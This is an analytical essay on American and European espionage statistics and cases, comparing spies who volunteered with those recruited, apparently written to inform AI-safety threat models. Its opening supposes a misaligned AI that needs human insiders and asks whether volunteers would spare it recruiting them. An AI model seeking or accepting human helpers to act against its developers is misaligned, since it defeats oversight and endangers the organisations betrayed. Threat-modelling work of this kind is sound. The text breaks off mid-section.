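# Volunteer and Recruited Spies, and Whether a Misaligned AI Would Need to Recruit Helpers

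## What counts as volunteering to spy

Espionage is secretly passing protected information to someone working against the country or organisation that holds it. Some people spy because an intelligence service, a friend or a relative asks them to. Others volunteer, as several of the best-known Cold War spies did. US Navy radioman John Walker, CIA officer Aldrich Ames and FBI agent Robert Hanssen all approached Soviet intelligence without being asked.

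Their cases bear on whether a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, would need to recruit human helpers. Such a system might need people to do things it could not do alone. If many human spies needed no persuading, some people might also come forward to help an AI without it having to find them and persuade, pay or deceive them. Whether they would depends partly on what volunteering is, and decades of recorded espionage cases can help work that out.

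### What a recruiter does and a volunteer skips

Recruiting a spy is usually slow. Burkett (2013), in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, an article in the CIA's journal, lists six stages: spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting, handling and training, and finally passing the agent to a new officer or ending contact. Spotting means finding people who could supply the information the service wants. The officer then assesses whether a candidate can actually supply it, what he wants from life, and whether he would cope under strain. Development takes longest, because the officer has to build a relationship and see how the candidate reacts to it. The officer makes the pitch, an open request to spy, only after that. If the candidate agrees, the officer becomes his handler, directing him and receiving the material he supplies.

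The officer looks above all for access, meaning what a person can reach, read, change or operate because of their position. American counterintelligence manuals mostly use the word more narrowly. *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (Reagan, 2014) collects several official definitions, and most of them concern the ability and opportunity to learn classified information. The wider sense is more useful because it covers a technician who can switch off a machine but can't read anything stored on it. An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's secrets or systems.

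The case of Nelson Drummond, a US Navy yeoman stationed in London, follows the stages closely. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), a study of 150 cases for a Defense Department research centre, describes how a Soviet "spotter" fell into conversation with Drummond in 1958 as he walked home from work. The man already knew a good deal about him, including that he was always in debt, so the spotting and much of the assessing had taken place before Drummond knew that anyone was interested in him. The man offered him £250, and Drummond spied for five years. When the Navy moved him back to the United States, his handler kept in touch and gave him a miniature camera to photograph the documents he dealt with as a clerk.

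Zoltan Szabo, who was already working for Hungarian military intelligence, had been assessing his friend Clyde Conrad, an American soldier in West Germany, for some time. Because of this preparation, the pitch took very little effort. When Szabo and a Hungarian colleague asked Conrad over a meal to spy, he agreed at once, and after lunch he walked into his division's headquarters and stole a pile of documents to prove that he meant it.

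A volunteer is a person who offers to spy or help without having been approached. This saves the service most of this work, because it doesn't need to spot him, develop him or pitch to him. It still has to assess him, late and in a hurry, when he is a stranger who may be lying about his access or working for the other side. It also has to handle him if it wants more than one delivery.

Herbig and Wiskoff break espionage down into obtaining the information, making contact with a recipient and handing the information over. A volunteer also has to find the recipient, whereas the service approaches a recruit, as Drummond's recipient approached him on the street. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a later study in the same series covering 209 people, notes that the FBI watches the entrances of the embassies that a would-be spy is likely to try.

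Volunteers who make the offer in person, typically at an embassy, are walk-ins. Those who write are write-ins, like Douglas Tsou, one of the Americans in the studies, who wrote to Taiwanese officials offering to help them with classified information. Official usage is looser. One definition in Reagan's glossary counts any unsolicited contact who provides information as a walk-in, which would include write-ins. The glossary also records that Soviet military intelligence officers used the term *dobrozhelatel*, or "well-wisher", while the KGB preferred "self-recruited agents". The KGB's term is more exact, since such people have in effect spotted and pitched to themselves.

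A recruit is someone asked to spy by an intelligence service, a relative or a friend. Recruits and volunteers need not be insiders. About a quarter of the Americans in Herbig and Wiskoff's study held no security clearance when they began. Andrew Daulton Lee had none, but his childhood friend Christopher Boyce worked for a defence contractor and could get into its vault. Boyce stole the documents, and Lee flew to Mexico City to sell them to the Soviets. Herbig lists both men as volunteers.

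### Contact, motive and direction

A spy is called a volunteer if he made the first contact. The word also tends to suggest that he had his own motives and decided for himself what to do, but in the recorded cases the three don't always occur together.

The test for volunteering has to be whether anyone had approached the person beforehand, rather than who first proposed spying, because a good recruiter may prefer the proposal to come from the other person. Burkett reproduces the advice that the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime forerunner of the CIA, gave its officers on approaching a possible agent. They were to sound him out with half-suggestions, keep a way out in case he refused, and let any concrete proposal come from him in the early stages. A man recruited this way might sincerely remember having offered his services.

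Volunteers and recruits often spy for the same reason. Herbig and Wiskoff found that money was among the motives of roughly 70 per cent of both groups. Drummond was recruited, but he was already in debt when a Soviet spotter offered him money. The clearest difference is coercion, which was a recorded motive for none of the 94 volunteers in the study but for seven of the 32 people recruited by a foreign service. The wish to please someone was also more common among people recruited by a friend or relative (12 of 22) than among volunteers (11 of 94).

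Herbig and Wiskoff drew these figures largely from press reports, and they warn that spies' accounts of their own motives shift in hindsight. Motives can also change during the work, sometimes because a handler changes them. Intelligence services encourage new spies, even those who say they do not care about money, to accept it early because people come to depend on it. Seventeen people in the study admitted that they began spying for another reason and continued for the money.

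A handler can direct a spy who volunteered, and this is where the ordinary picture of the volunteer is most misleading. In 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington, hoping to escape bankruptcy. In Burkett's account, he meant to sell information only once, for $50,000, about some CIA sources he suspected of being double agents. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief at the embassy, paid him and then set out to make sure he came back. Without threatening him, Cherkashin told Ames that the KGB's one concern was his safety and that it would follow any rules he laid down. He then pointed out that the KGB could not protect Ames without knowing which of its own officers could tell the CIA about him. Ames wrote a list of names.

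This account comes from Cherkashin's memoir, and a retired officer has reason to exaggerate his own skill. But Ames undoubtedly went on spying until his arrest in 1994, and he earned an estimated $2.7 million. He made the first contact and had his own motive, and a professional began directing him within one conversation.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

Robert Lee Johnson is harder to classify. He was a US Army sergeant in West Berlin, bitter because the Army had passed him over for promotion. In February 1953 he crossed into East Berlin and, according to Jushkin's *The man who handed hundreds of American secrets to the KGB*, asked the Soviet garrison command for asylum for himself and his mistress. He did not offer to spy. In Damn Interesting's account, *The Spy Who Loved Nothing*, three KGB men listened without much enthusiasm and invited him back in two weeks. According to Herbig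 and Wiskoff, the KGB then persuaded him that his revenge would be sweeter if he returned to his post and supplied classified information from there.

Johnson had little of value to give until 1962, when he began work at the Armed Forces Courier Center outside Paris, which handled sealed pouches bound for American commands across Europe. The KGB trained him and watched him closely. He took pouches from a triple-locked vault and handed them to the Soviets, who copied the contents overnight and resealed the pouches. Johnson then put them back. No one noticed until his wife, who had also spied for the KGB, confessed to the FBI in 1964. Jushkin's account suggests that this success was partly planned, because KGB officers had decided to get an agent into the centre and found Johnson's name while searching their files for someone suitable. They went back to the spotting stage with a man who had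 volunteered almost a decade earlier.

American writers disagree about whether Johnson was a volunteer. Thompson, a US Army historian, writes in a short piece, *Two Cold War Spies Arrested (5 APR 1965)*, that the KGB recruited him in 1953. Herbig and Wiskoff use him as an example of a volunteer, and Herbig's 2017 list also marks him as one. Their label seems better. Johnson made the approach and had his own grievance, and a soldier who asks to change sides is offering himself even if he has not thought about how he might be used. But a single label cannot also show that the KGB came up with the idea of spying and the plan that made him valuable.

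Johnson also drew in a friend, James Allen Mintkenbaugh, another Army sergeant. He did this on his own initiative, which annoyed his handlers, but they accepted Mintkenbaugh. John Walker was about to leave the Navy in the mid-1970s and feared that losing his access would end his spying, so over the following years he brought in his best friend, Jerry Whitworth, then his brother Arthur and his son Michael. No intelligence officer had picked out or tried to recruit any of these people, so they may have looked much like volunteers to the KGB. But each of them spied because somebody asked, so Herbig lists all four as recruits.

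For this reason Herbig and Wiskoff sort their cases into three groups: volunteers, people recruited by family or friends, and people recruited by a foreign intelligence service. The second group is easy to overlook when discussing volunteers. In the 18 cases where the recruiter's own history is known, half of the recruiters had themselves volunteered. One volunteer can therefore bring in others who would not have volunteered.

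Some intelligence services now advertise openly for sources. A person who responds has been invited but not individually chosen, and neither American study has a separate category for such people. The nearest case in Herbig's study is Hassan Abujihaad, a signalman on a US Navy destroyer. Late in 2000 he began ordering videos from Azzam Publications, a jihadist website run from London, and wrote to its staff to praise their cause. American prosecutors later described the founder's websites as a recruitment and propaganda tool for al-Qaeda. British police found the route of Abujihaad's battle group on a disk in the founder's house, and in 2008 a court convicted Abujihaad of disclosing it. Herbig counts him as a volunteer. People who answer advertisements seem to belong in the same category, because a message addressed to everyone leaves each reader to decide whether to step forward. Under this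 classification, a volunteer's offer may be partly prompted.

Leakers raise a different difficulty because they may have nobody directing them. Wilder (2017), in *Why Spy Now?*, a psychologist's article in the CIA's journal, distinguishes espionage from leaking by where the information goes. A spy gives it secretly to a party he knows is working against his country, usually through a handler who tries to keep him undetected and supplying material. A leaker makes it public, usually through journalists or the internet. Journalists protect their sources and check what they receive, but they don't normally manage a source over the long term as an intelligence officer would. Most leakers are also unpaid. Wilder calls unintended disclosures "spilling".

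Most leakers would count as volunteers if first contact were the only test. Unlike Ames, they usually choose what to release and when to stop. Herbig still counts leaks as one of five types of espionage and marks leakers with the same letters as other spies. Chelsea Manning, the Army intelligence analyst who gave a vast collection of documents to WikiLeaks, is listed as a volunteer whose recipient was the "United States". Herbig uses that entry when information went to other Americans, usually the press. Seven people on the list have it, and six of them are volunteers. Herbig's chapter on leaks includes a case study of Edward Snowden, the contractor who gave National Security Agency files to journalists in 2013, but he is not among the 209 people on the list.

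The American studies also include people who tried to spy and failed, so a volunteer in these studies may never have reached a foreign intelligence service. Bruce Ott, an Air Force airman deep in debt, contacted the Soviet consulate in San Francisco in 1986 and then tried to pass documents to FBI agents he took for Soviets. He is on the list as a volunteer for the Soviet Union.

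## How many American and European spies volunteered

Most of the figures on how people become spies come from the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the US Defense Department set up in 1986 after John Walker's spy ring was exposed. Its researchers built a database of Americans who spied or tried to, and in the version published in 2017, 58 per cent of them had volunteered. The share is lower among those who passed information, and it is unknown among undiscovered spies.

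### Four studies of one database

The centre has published four studies from the database. Suzanne Wood and Martin Wiskoff wrote the first, in 1992, about 117 Americans. Herbig and Wiskoff's 2002 study covered 150 cases, the 2008 study covered 173, and Herbig's 2017 study covered 209. Each study reuses most of the cases from the one before, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The later studies are useful mainly for the cases they add. Some of these are old cases that surfaced late, such as Marta Velazquez's, which became known only after 2008.

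The researchers drew on newspapers, magazines, biographies, and existing collections of case histories. They also searched several federal agencies' classified files for missing details but kept classified material out of the database. Over many years, several coders used a detailed codebook to record whether each person had volunteered and, if not, who had recruited him.

The database includes people without espionage convictions. Herbig's criteria cover failed attempts and people who admitted that they intended to spy. If there was clear evidence against them, the criteria also cover people who defected, killed themselves before their trials ended, received immunity, took a discharge from the armed forces, or pleaded guilty to a lesser offense such as mishandling documents. American prosecutors often accept such pleas in exchange for information or to keep secrets out of open court, so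 a list of espionage convictions alone would be much shorter.

The definition of espionage has also widened. By 2017 Herbig was counting leaks, acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, breaches of export controls, and economic espionage, as well as what she calls classic espionage, the passing of national security information to a foreign government. Classic espionage makes up about 95 per cent of the cases that began before 1990 but only 78 per cent of those since.

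Some newer cases don't fit the idea of a volunteer spy well. John Reece Roth, an emeritus physics professor at the University of Tennessee, let graduate students from China and Iran work on research for an Air Force drone contract, despite warnings that this was illegal. He also took documents to China to present his findings. Herbig groups him with those who made contact in some way other than being recruited, so he counts as a volunteer. But he seems to have been pursuing his research rather than offering to spy.

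Volunteers make up 59 per cent of the people who began spying after 1990. Excluding the six volunteers who leaked their information to other Americans lowers that share only slightly, to 55 or 56 per cent.

### Volunteers and recruits since 1947

Herbig groups people by when they began spying, regardless of when they were discovered. Her figures leave out two people she does not place in either group.

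| Espionage began | Volunteers | Recruited by a foreign service | Recruited by family or friends | Volunteers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 34 | 26 | 7 | 51% |
| 1980–1989 | 47 | 15 | 12 | 64% |
| 1990–2015 | 39 | 16 | 11 | 59% |
| All | 120 | 57 | 30 | 58% |

Volunteers have outnumbered recruits in every period, though by only one person between 1947 and 1979. The difference in the share of volunteers between the first period and the last is also small. If the coders had counted five of the recent volunteers as recruits, the recent share would drop to 52 per cent, and a coder could easily classify cases like Robert Lee Johnson's either way.

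The periods differ greatly in length, so yearly rates compare them better than totals. Known espionage rose generally in the 1980s, and the number of known volunteers rose faster than the number of known recruits. About one known volunteer a year began spying before the 1980s, nearly five a year during the decade, and one and a half a year afterward. For known recruits, the rate was about one a year before the 1980s, 2.7 a year during the decade, and about one a year afterward.

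An older study gives a higher share of volunteers. In 1988 Sandia, working for the Department of Energy, examined 111 cases of espionage against the United States or its allies and found that 70 per cent of the spies had volunteered. Herbig and Wiskoff, who describe the study, say it contained little data to support its findings. The study also covered cases only up to 1987, in the middle of the surge.

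Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 87 recruits, and friends or relatives recruited the other 30. Foreign services therefore recruited little more than a quarter of the people in the table themselves. They tended to choose people with connections abroad. Herbig and Wiskoff found that a foreign service had recruited two-fifths of the spies who had foreign relatives, close relationships or business ties, but only 6 per cent of those who had none. Among spies who were naturalised citizens, 46 per cent were recruited by a foreign service and 42 per cent volunteered. Among native-born Americans, 17 per cent were recruited by a foreign service and 68 per cent volunteered.

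The share of spies who volunteered depends partly on how hard foreign services try to recruit and whom they can reach. Recruiting more spies lowers that share even if just as many people volunteer.

Of the 107 volunteers whose method is known, 58 telephoned or walked into an embassy. Another 20 contacted a foreign agent, usually a military intelligence officer or an attaché, and nine used a go-between. Herbig writes that 39 per cent of volunteers in the 1980s approached an embassy, but the percentage in her table is out of everyone who began spying in that decade, including recruits. Of the 45 volunteers, 28 (62 per cent) approached an embassy.

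After 1990, the share of volunteers who went to an embassy fell to 13 of 29, partly because some had turned to the internet. Herbig's table lists six who used the internet and eight who used other methods, but her text reverses these numbers, so either the table or the text is presumably wrong. Either way, more of these volunteers went to an embassy than went online.

### Volunteers who never delivered anything

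Like Bruce Ott, many of the volunteers in these totals were caught by investigators before they had passed any information. The American studies call such people intercepted. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 38 per cent of volunteers were intercepted, compared with 9 per cent of people recruited by family or friends and 3 per cent of people recruited by a foreign service. These percentages correspond to the following numbers of people.

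| How they began | Cases | Intercepted | Passed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | 94 | 36 | 58 |
| Recruited by family or friends | 22 | 2 | 20 |
| Recruited by a foreign service | 32 | 1 | 31 |

Ninety-four of these 148 people (64 per cent) volunteered, as did 58 of the 109 who passed information (53 per cent). Herbig and Wiskoff write in their summary that volunteers outnumbered recruits two to one, but the ratio in their figures is about 1.7 to one, and only 1.1 to one among those who passed information.

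Volunteers probably fail more often because they usually have to make first contact themselves, often by visiting a building or calling a telephone line that the FBI is monitoring. When a foreign service recruits someone, it chooses when and where to approach them, and it can avoid anyone who seems to be under surveillance.

Randy Jeffries, who worked for a government contractor in the 1980s, took home classified pages and called the Soviet Military Office to say he was coming. The FBI noted his visit and a second one. Agents posing as Soviets then phoned him and offered to meet him in a hotel. Jeffries told them that he had already handed over more than 40 pages as samples, and he asked for $5,000. The FBI reached many others before they made contact with the Soviets.

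The comparison also makes recruiting look safer than it is. The database leaves out people who refused an intelligence officer's request to spy, because they committed no espionage, but it includes volunteers who tried to spy and failed. The 3 per cent figure shows how rarely investigators caught a foreign service's recruits before they delivered anything. It doesn't measure how many other people those services approached unsuccessfully.

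### The surge of the 1980s

About three-quarters of the interceptions in Herbig and Wiskoff's study took place in the 1980s. The number of Americans known to have been spying or trying to spy peaked at 35 in 1985. Herbig attributes the decade's failures to young enlisted servicemen who tried to spy for money and usually failed. Fifty-five per cent of those who began in the 1980s were under 30, compared with 38 per cent of those who began earlier and 16 per cent of those who began later. Most of the young servicemen had no education beyond high school. Of the 39 people intercepted in the earlier study, 37 were offering Defense Department information.

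In 1985, Edward Buchanan, a student in Air Force training, offered classified information to the East Germans and the Soviets. He had no classified documents yet, but he planned to start spying as soon as he got his clearance. Air Force investigators caught him in a sting. Three years later, the Air Force published a study of 23 of its own people who had spied or tried to. According to Herbig and Wiskoff, the study concluded that many of them seemed to have turned to espionage because they had the chance, and that they were not very different from other Air Force personnel.

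Such cases also became more visible. The government often avoided prosecuting spies because a trial could expose secrets, but it began to change this policy in the mid-to-late 1970s. Congress then passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs secret surveillance of suspected foreign agents, and the Classified Information Procedures Act, which governs the use of secrets in court. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute a threefold increase in the espionage cases made public in the 1980s partly to the new policy and laws.

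A failed volunteer is also easier to prosecute. The undercover agents who met him can testify, and because his information never reached a foreign government, prosecutors have less to keep secret in court. The surge probably reflected both a real increase in young volunteers and a greater willingness to prosecute them.

Volunteers were most numerous in the 1980s, but so many were intercepted before passing anything that recruits may have overtaken them in the number who delivered secrets. Herbig counts 29 interceptions among the 74 people who began spying in that decade. Herbig and Wiskoff found only three intercepted recruits in more than half a century, so at least 26 of the 29 were probably volunteers. That would leave 18 to 21 volunteers who passed secrets, compared with 24 to 27 recruits.

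Passing information is a low standard, however. Jeffries met it with his sample pages, as Aldrich Ames did with his list of names. The counts don't measure how much harm each person did, and long prison sentences and large payments are at best rough signs of it.

### Spies missing from the record

The database leaves out spies who were never identified. Herbig and Wiskoff point out that it also can't include spies whose cases remain classified, and that the government has identified others without prosecuting them. The shares of volunteers and recruits will still be about right if both groups are equally likely to be missing, but otherwise they could be wrong in either direction.

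Suppose that 50 of 100 spies volunteered and the other 50 were recruited. If the authorities catch 40 per cent of the volunteers and 20 per cent of the recruits, they will catch 20 volunteers and 10 recruits. Anyone who counts only the caught spies will conclude that two-thirds of spies volunteer, although the true share is half. If the catch rates are reversed, volunteers will seem to be only a third.

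The ratio of volunteers to recruits among known spies is the true ratio multiplied by how many times as likely volunteers are as recruits to become known. Herbig's figures give a ratio of 120 to 87, which makes volunteers 58 per cent of the known spies. If volunteers were twice as likely as recruits to become known, their true share would be about 41 per cent. If they were half as likely, it would be about 73 per cent.

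There are reasons to expect errors of both kinds. The high rate of interception suggests that volunteers are easier to catch, at least at the start. But a volunteer who isn't caught at first contact may be harder to find than a recruit. A service that has spotted and developed a recruit will have a file on him, and one of its officers could pass its contents to the other side. If a volunteer keeps his name from his handlers, a defector can reveal less about him.

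The number of missing spies can be very large. American codebreakers spent decades reading Soviet intelligence cables from the Second World War, in a project called Venona that the National Security Agency kept secret until 1995. About 350 Americans appear in the cables under code names as people helping Soviet intelligence. Herbig and Wiskoff name seven American defendants in their description of early Cold War prosecutions. The wartime spies fall outside the database, which starts in 1947, but a researcher who counted them by their trials would have missed nearly all of them.

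Spies who go undetected for a long time also enter the record late. Herbig and Wiskoff classed 70 per cent of the Americans who began spying in the 1990s as volunteers. In PERSEREC's 2008 study, volunteers were two-thirds of those who had begun since 1990, and by 2017 the figure had fallen to 59 per cent. Part of the fall may have occurred because recruits were discovered late, though the later studies also covered more years and more kinds of offence.

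The same delay casts some doubt on a trend that Herbig calls heartening. The share of spies who spied for five years or more fell from 37 per cent in the first group to 26 per cent in the 1980s and 18 per cent after 1990. But someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and the figures leave out anyone still spying undetected then.

### Convictions in Europe

The European evidence is newer, and the published findings focus on who the spies were and which country they worked for. *Espionage by Europeans* (Jonsson, 2024) followed the method of the American studies, using court convictions from 2010 to 2021 in European countries that belong to NATO or the EU. The people convicted were overwhelmingly male, as in the United States. Most were middle-aged and most worked outside defence and intelligence agencies. Russia was by far the main instigator, and a large proportion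 of the cases came from northern Europe.

The Swedish Defence Research Agency (2022) reported in its announcement of an earlier version of this work that 62 people were involved, of whom courts had convicted 42. The Polish research institute PISM, using the agency's data, counts 59 proceedings against EU citizens and the same 42 convictions. On either count, around 30 per cent of the known cases had not led to a conviction. The American researchers would have kept some of the unconvicted people in their database, so the American and European figures cover slightly different groups.

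In 2026 the agency published a larger study, *Spies Among Us*, of 70 people convicted in 20 European countries between 2008 and 2024. According to Nordic Defence Sector, the researchers used open sources and interviewed prosecutors and journalists in those countries. Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that 47 of the 70 had links to Russia and six had links to China, the second most common country.

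Neither of these accounts divides the 70 into volunteers and recruits, so they don't give a European percentage to compare with the American 58 percent. They do describe a good deal of recruiting. The researchers told Nordic Defence Sector that they saw quick, opportunistic recruitment for limited tasks as well as long-term infiltration, and that whoever hires people for these tasks does not care whether they are caught. About a third of the 70 worked with someone else, such as a partner or colleague. That person may have recruited some of them, as happened with 30 of the Americans, but working together doesn't show who recruited whom.

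Disposable agents, people hired for one or a few low-level tasks and then dropped, could considerably change the share of volunteers among convicted spies in Europe. If a service makes no effort to protect them, they will keep being caught and tried while more careful spies go unnoticed. If a handler approached them individually, they would lower the share. If they answered a public advertisement, they would count as volunteers and raise it.

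National policy also affects which spies end up in court. *Europe is split over how to thwart Putin's spies* (Fitzwilliam, 2024) reports that Estonia chose to pursue spies aggressively and publicise their trials, whereas governments used to deal with such cases quietly. In a summary of the 2026 study by Breached.Company, Estonia has 19 of the 70 convictions and Germany has eight, although Germany has about 60 times as many people. Estonia borders Russia and may well have more spies for its size, but it seems unlikely to have more than twice as many as Germany. Even Estonia can be slow to find spies. Viacheslav Morozov, a professor of political theory at its most prestigious university, had been spying for Moscow for 14 years before he was caught.

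The law differs from country to country too. Tom Røseth, who studies intelligence at the Norwegian Defence University College, told Science Norway that many countries' laws date from a time when the police almost had to catch a spy in the act. He said encrypted apps now make it nearly impossible to trace or prove what spies are doing. To win a conviction, a prosecutor usually needs to show what the spy handed over and to whom. The trial may never establish who contacted whom first unless the spy confesses or the early messages survive.

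## Whether the most damaging spies were volunteers

A count of cases gives Randy Jeffries, who handed over some sample pages, the same weight as Aldrich Ames, who betrayed nearly every Soviet agent he knew of. Two retired KGB officers who dealt with the most famous American spies said they had hardly needed to look for them. Boris Solomatin, who ran the KGB's Washington station when John Walker came in, told the journalist Pete Earley in Crime Library's *Boris Solomatin Interview* that very few Americans could be enticed to spy, and that most spies came to the KGB and volunteered. Victor Cherkashin, who oversaw the handling of both Ames and Robert Hanssen, wrote in his memoir that intelligence services recruit very few agents, because most spies recruit themselves when they get the chance. *Spy Handler*, Ehrman's (2005) review of the memoir for the CIA's journal, includes this among the book's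 worthwhile observations, though Ehrman was an analyst at the agency and did not claim to speak from experience of running agents.

Neither KGB officer had much reason to exaggerate the point. Solomatin received the Order of the Red Banner for recruiting Walker, and the subtitle of Cherkashin's memoir describes him as the man who recruited Hanssen and Ames, so both lost some credit by admitting that their agents had volunteered. But both had worked in Washington, where the FBI's constant watch on the Soviet embassy made it hard to cultivate anyone. Herbig and Wiskoff found that three-quarters of volunteers began spying inside the United States, while just over half of those recruited by a foreign service began abroad. A KGB officer in Washington would therefore probably have seen a higher proportion of volunteers than a colleague in Vienna or East Berlin.

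Solomatin and Cherkashin were also talking about how most spies start, which doesn't show who did the most harm. Serov (1962), the head of Soviet military intelligence, said in his lecture *Work With Walk-ins* that walk-ins played a significant role. But he added that most of the people who regularly came to Soviet embassies offering help brought inventions or documents of no value. So there could be many volunteers, most of them useless, and the most damaging spies could still be among them.

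### Walker, Ames, Hanssen and Fuchs

In October 1967 Walker was a watch officer at the Navy's Atlantic submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, and short of money because a bar he owned was doing badly. According to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), he copied a secret document at work, drove to Washington the next day and walked into the Soviet embassy. He brought the next month's key list for a cipher machine called the KL-47. A key list gives the machine's settings, so anyone with both the machine and the list can read the messages. In January 1968 Walker delivered a list for another machine, the KW-7, and later that month North Korea captured an American spy ship with a KW-7 on board.

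Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1985, said that Walker's material had let the KGB decipher more than a million messages. Walker maintained that he had mostly supplied old key lists and that the KGB never pressed him for current ones, but few writers on the case believe him. He spied for almost 18 years. The FBI arrested him in May 1985 only because his former wife had reported him.

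Ames began spying in April 1985 and continued until his arrest in February 1994. For a year and a half before his first approach, he had headed the CIA's counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) found that this post let him gain access to every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide. He later admitted in court to betraying virtually all the Soviet agents he knew of, whether they worked for the CIA or other services. At least ten of them died, and he compromised more than 100 operations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Underlining a Monumental CIA Snafu*.

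Hanssen volunteered twice. In 1979, three years after joining the FBI, he took a document to a New York company run by an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. He made two more deliveries, received about $20,000 in all, and stopped in 1981. In October 1985 he wrote to a senior KGB officer promising a box of secret documents. The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs' *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) lists some of the secrets he then disclosed, including a complete compendium of American double-agent operations and a limitation in the National Security Agency's ability to read Soviet communications. The commission describes 22 years of espionage, but the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) more accurately calls it intermittent, since he took long breaks.

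Klaus Fuchs may have given away something more valuable than any of them. A German communist and physicist who had taken refuge in Britain, he was working on atomic bomb research there in 1941 when he asked a fellow communist to put him in touch with Soviet intelligence. He counts as a volunteer even though he used a go-between. He later went to Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, and he passed information for about eight years in all. USNI News rates Walker's ring above almost every other spy ring of the Cold War but acknowledges that atomic secrets were intrinsically more valuable.

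### Philby, Chin, Conrad and Montes

Kim Philby had no secrets to give when Soviet intelligence recruited him in 1934. He was 22, a convinced communist recently out of Cambridge. Arnold Deutsch, a Soviet officer working under cover in London, persuaded him to hide his politics and look for a career that would be useful to the Soviets. Philby joined British foreign intelligence in 1940, ran its anti-Soviet section, and later handled its dealings with the CIA in Washington. The Moscow Times' *Meet the Top Agents of the Cold War Spy Club* (2014) calls him the most successful of the Cambridge Five, a group of Britons who spied for the Soviet Union. He fled to Moscow in 1963.

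Larry Wu-tai Chin seems to have begun working for the Chinese Communists as a college student in the 1940s. He then took a job with the US Army in China and joined the CIA in 1952. For years he smuggled secret documents out of the agency and flew to other cities to give them to Chinese couriers. Herbig and Wiskoff say he spied for 33 years.

Ana Montes's spying for Cuba began in a similar way. According to American prosecutors, Marta Velazquez befriended her at graduate school in Washington and introduced her to Cuban intelligence in 1984. Montes joined the Defense Intelligence Agency the following year, became its leading analyst on Cuba, and passed what she learned to the Cubans until the FBI arrested her in September 2001.

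Clyde Conrad was already looking after the classified war plans of an American infantry division in West Germany when his friend Zoltan Szabo recruited him as a spy. Camp (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies*, dates his recruitment to 1975 at the latest. Conrad gave Hungary NATO's plans for fighting a war in Europe, with the locations of missile sites, fuel pipelines and ammunition dumps. The West German authorities did not arrest him until 1988.

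Philby, Chin and Montes all agreed to help before they had much worth stealing, and then took jobs that gave them access to secrets. Volunteers rarely do this, though Edward Buchanan, an Air Force trainee caught in a sting, was an exception. A service that recruits a student has to wait years for secrets and may never get any, but it can help the student choose a career with access to them.

### Payment and prison sentences

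Herbig and Wiskoff identify only four Americans who may have received $1 million or more: Ames, Walker, Chin and Conrad. Two volunteered and two were recruited. Four people are too few to prove anything, and the figures are doubtful. John J. O'Connor, writing in the New York Times, put Walker's total at $350,000, which would leave one volunteer and two recruits. Hanssen is not on the list because he received a little over $600,000 in cash and diamonds. His handlers also told him they were holding $800,000 for him in Moscow, and counting that money would add him to the list as another volunteer.

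Pay is a poor measure of damage because it depends so much on what the spy wants and how well he bargains. In 1985 Hanssen asked the KGB for $100,000 for his first box of documents and got $50,000. Montes took no salary from Cuba. Herbig and Wiskoff found 28 people who had helped pass information and apparently received nothing for it, nine of them because they acted out of ideological commitment.

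A service can also pay well for secrets and then waste them. Camp describes Elyesa Bazna, valet to the British ambassador in Turkey, who sold the Germans photographs of top-level Allied documents in 1943 and 1944 for £15,000 a roll, which they paid in counterfeit notes. The Germans made little use of the material because rival officials fought over it and Nazi leaders disliked what it implied about the war.

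Among spies whose prison sentences are known, 35 per cent of volunteers received 20 years or more, compared with 40 per cent of people recruited by family or friends and 30 per cent of people recruited by a foreign service. But the volunteers include many who were intercepted before they delivered anything, and only 21 per cent of intercepted spies received such long terms. If intercepted volunteers were sentenced like intercepted spies in general, then roughly 45 per cent of the volunteers who did pass information received 20 years or more. That would be level with or slightly above the share for people recruited by family or friends, and well above the share for people recruited by a foreign service.

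Judges consider much besides damage. Herbig and Wiskoff note that courts martial have tended to be harsher than civilian courts, and that sentences varied with prosecution policy and with relations between the United States and the country that received the secrets. Within Walker's ring, sentences bore little relation to the harm each man did. His brother Arthur, who had supplied ships' repair records and damage-control manuals, received three life terms. His friend Jerry Whitworth received 365 years. Walker made a deal with prosecutors and received one life term.

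Some of the most important spies have no comparable prison sentence. Chin killed himself in his cell before sentencing. Philby never stood trial. Fuchs received 14 years, the maximum under British law for giving secrets to a country that was an ally at the time. Herbig and Wiskoff left Montes out of their figures because the court had not yet sentenced her.

Governments also hide evidence of damage. *Cold War Spies* (Taylor and Snow, 1997), a study of 139 espionage cases, notes that at the trial of Julius Rosenberg, a member of the wartime atomic spy ring, American prosecutors did not use the most damaging evidence against him because it would have exposed secret methods.

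Ranking these spies by the damage they did would be hard even with access to every file. When Earley asked whether Walker was the KGB's most important spy, Solomatin objected in the Crime Library interview that every serious source has his own speciality. Elsewhere he contrasted Ames, whose list of names was useful once, with Walker, who helped the KGB understand over many years how the American military thought. Conrad's war plans would have mattered most if war had broken out. General Glenn Otis, a senior American commander in Europe, testified that the West would certainly have been defeated if the Soviets had attacked with Conrad's information.

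It is hard to separate the harm Ames did from the harm Hanssen did. In 1985 both men named the same three Soviet officers working for the Americans, and the Soviets executed two of them. Hanssen had also named Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU general who was one of the CIA's best sources, in 1979, but the KGB did not arrest him until 1986, after Ames had named him too. Adding the deaths attributed to Ames to those attributed to Hanssen would count some victims twice.

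### Why a volunteer can be unusually valuable

An insider knows what material he can reach, while an intelligence officer looking for a source has to guess from outside. Few officers could have picked Walker out of the Navy's many radiomen, or known what he was handling that week. Walker chose a key list as his sample because he understood its value, and Solomatin, who normally would not have met a volunteer himself, spent two hours with him.

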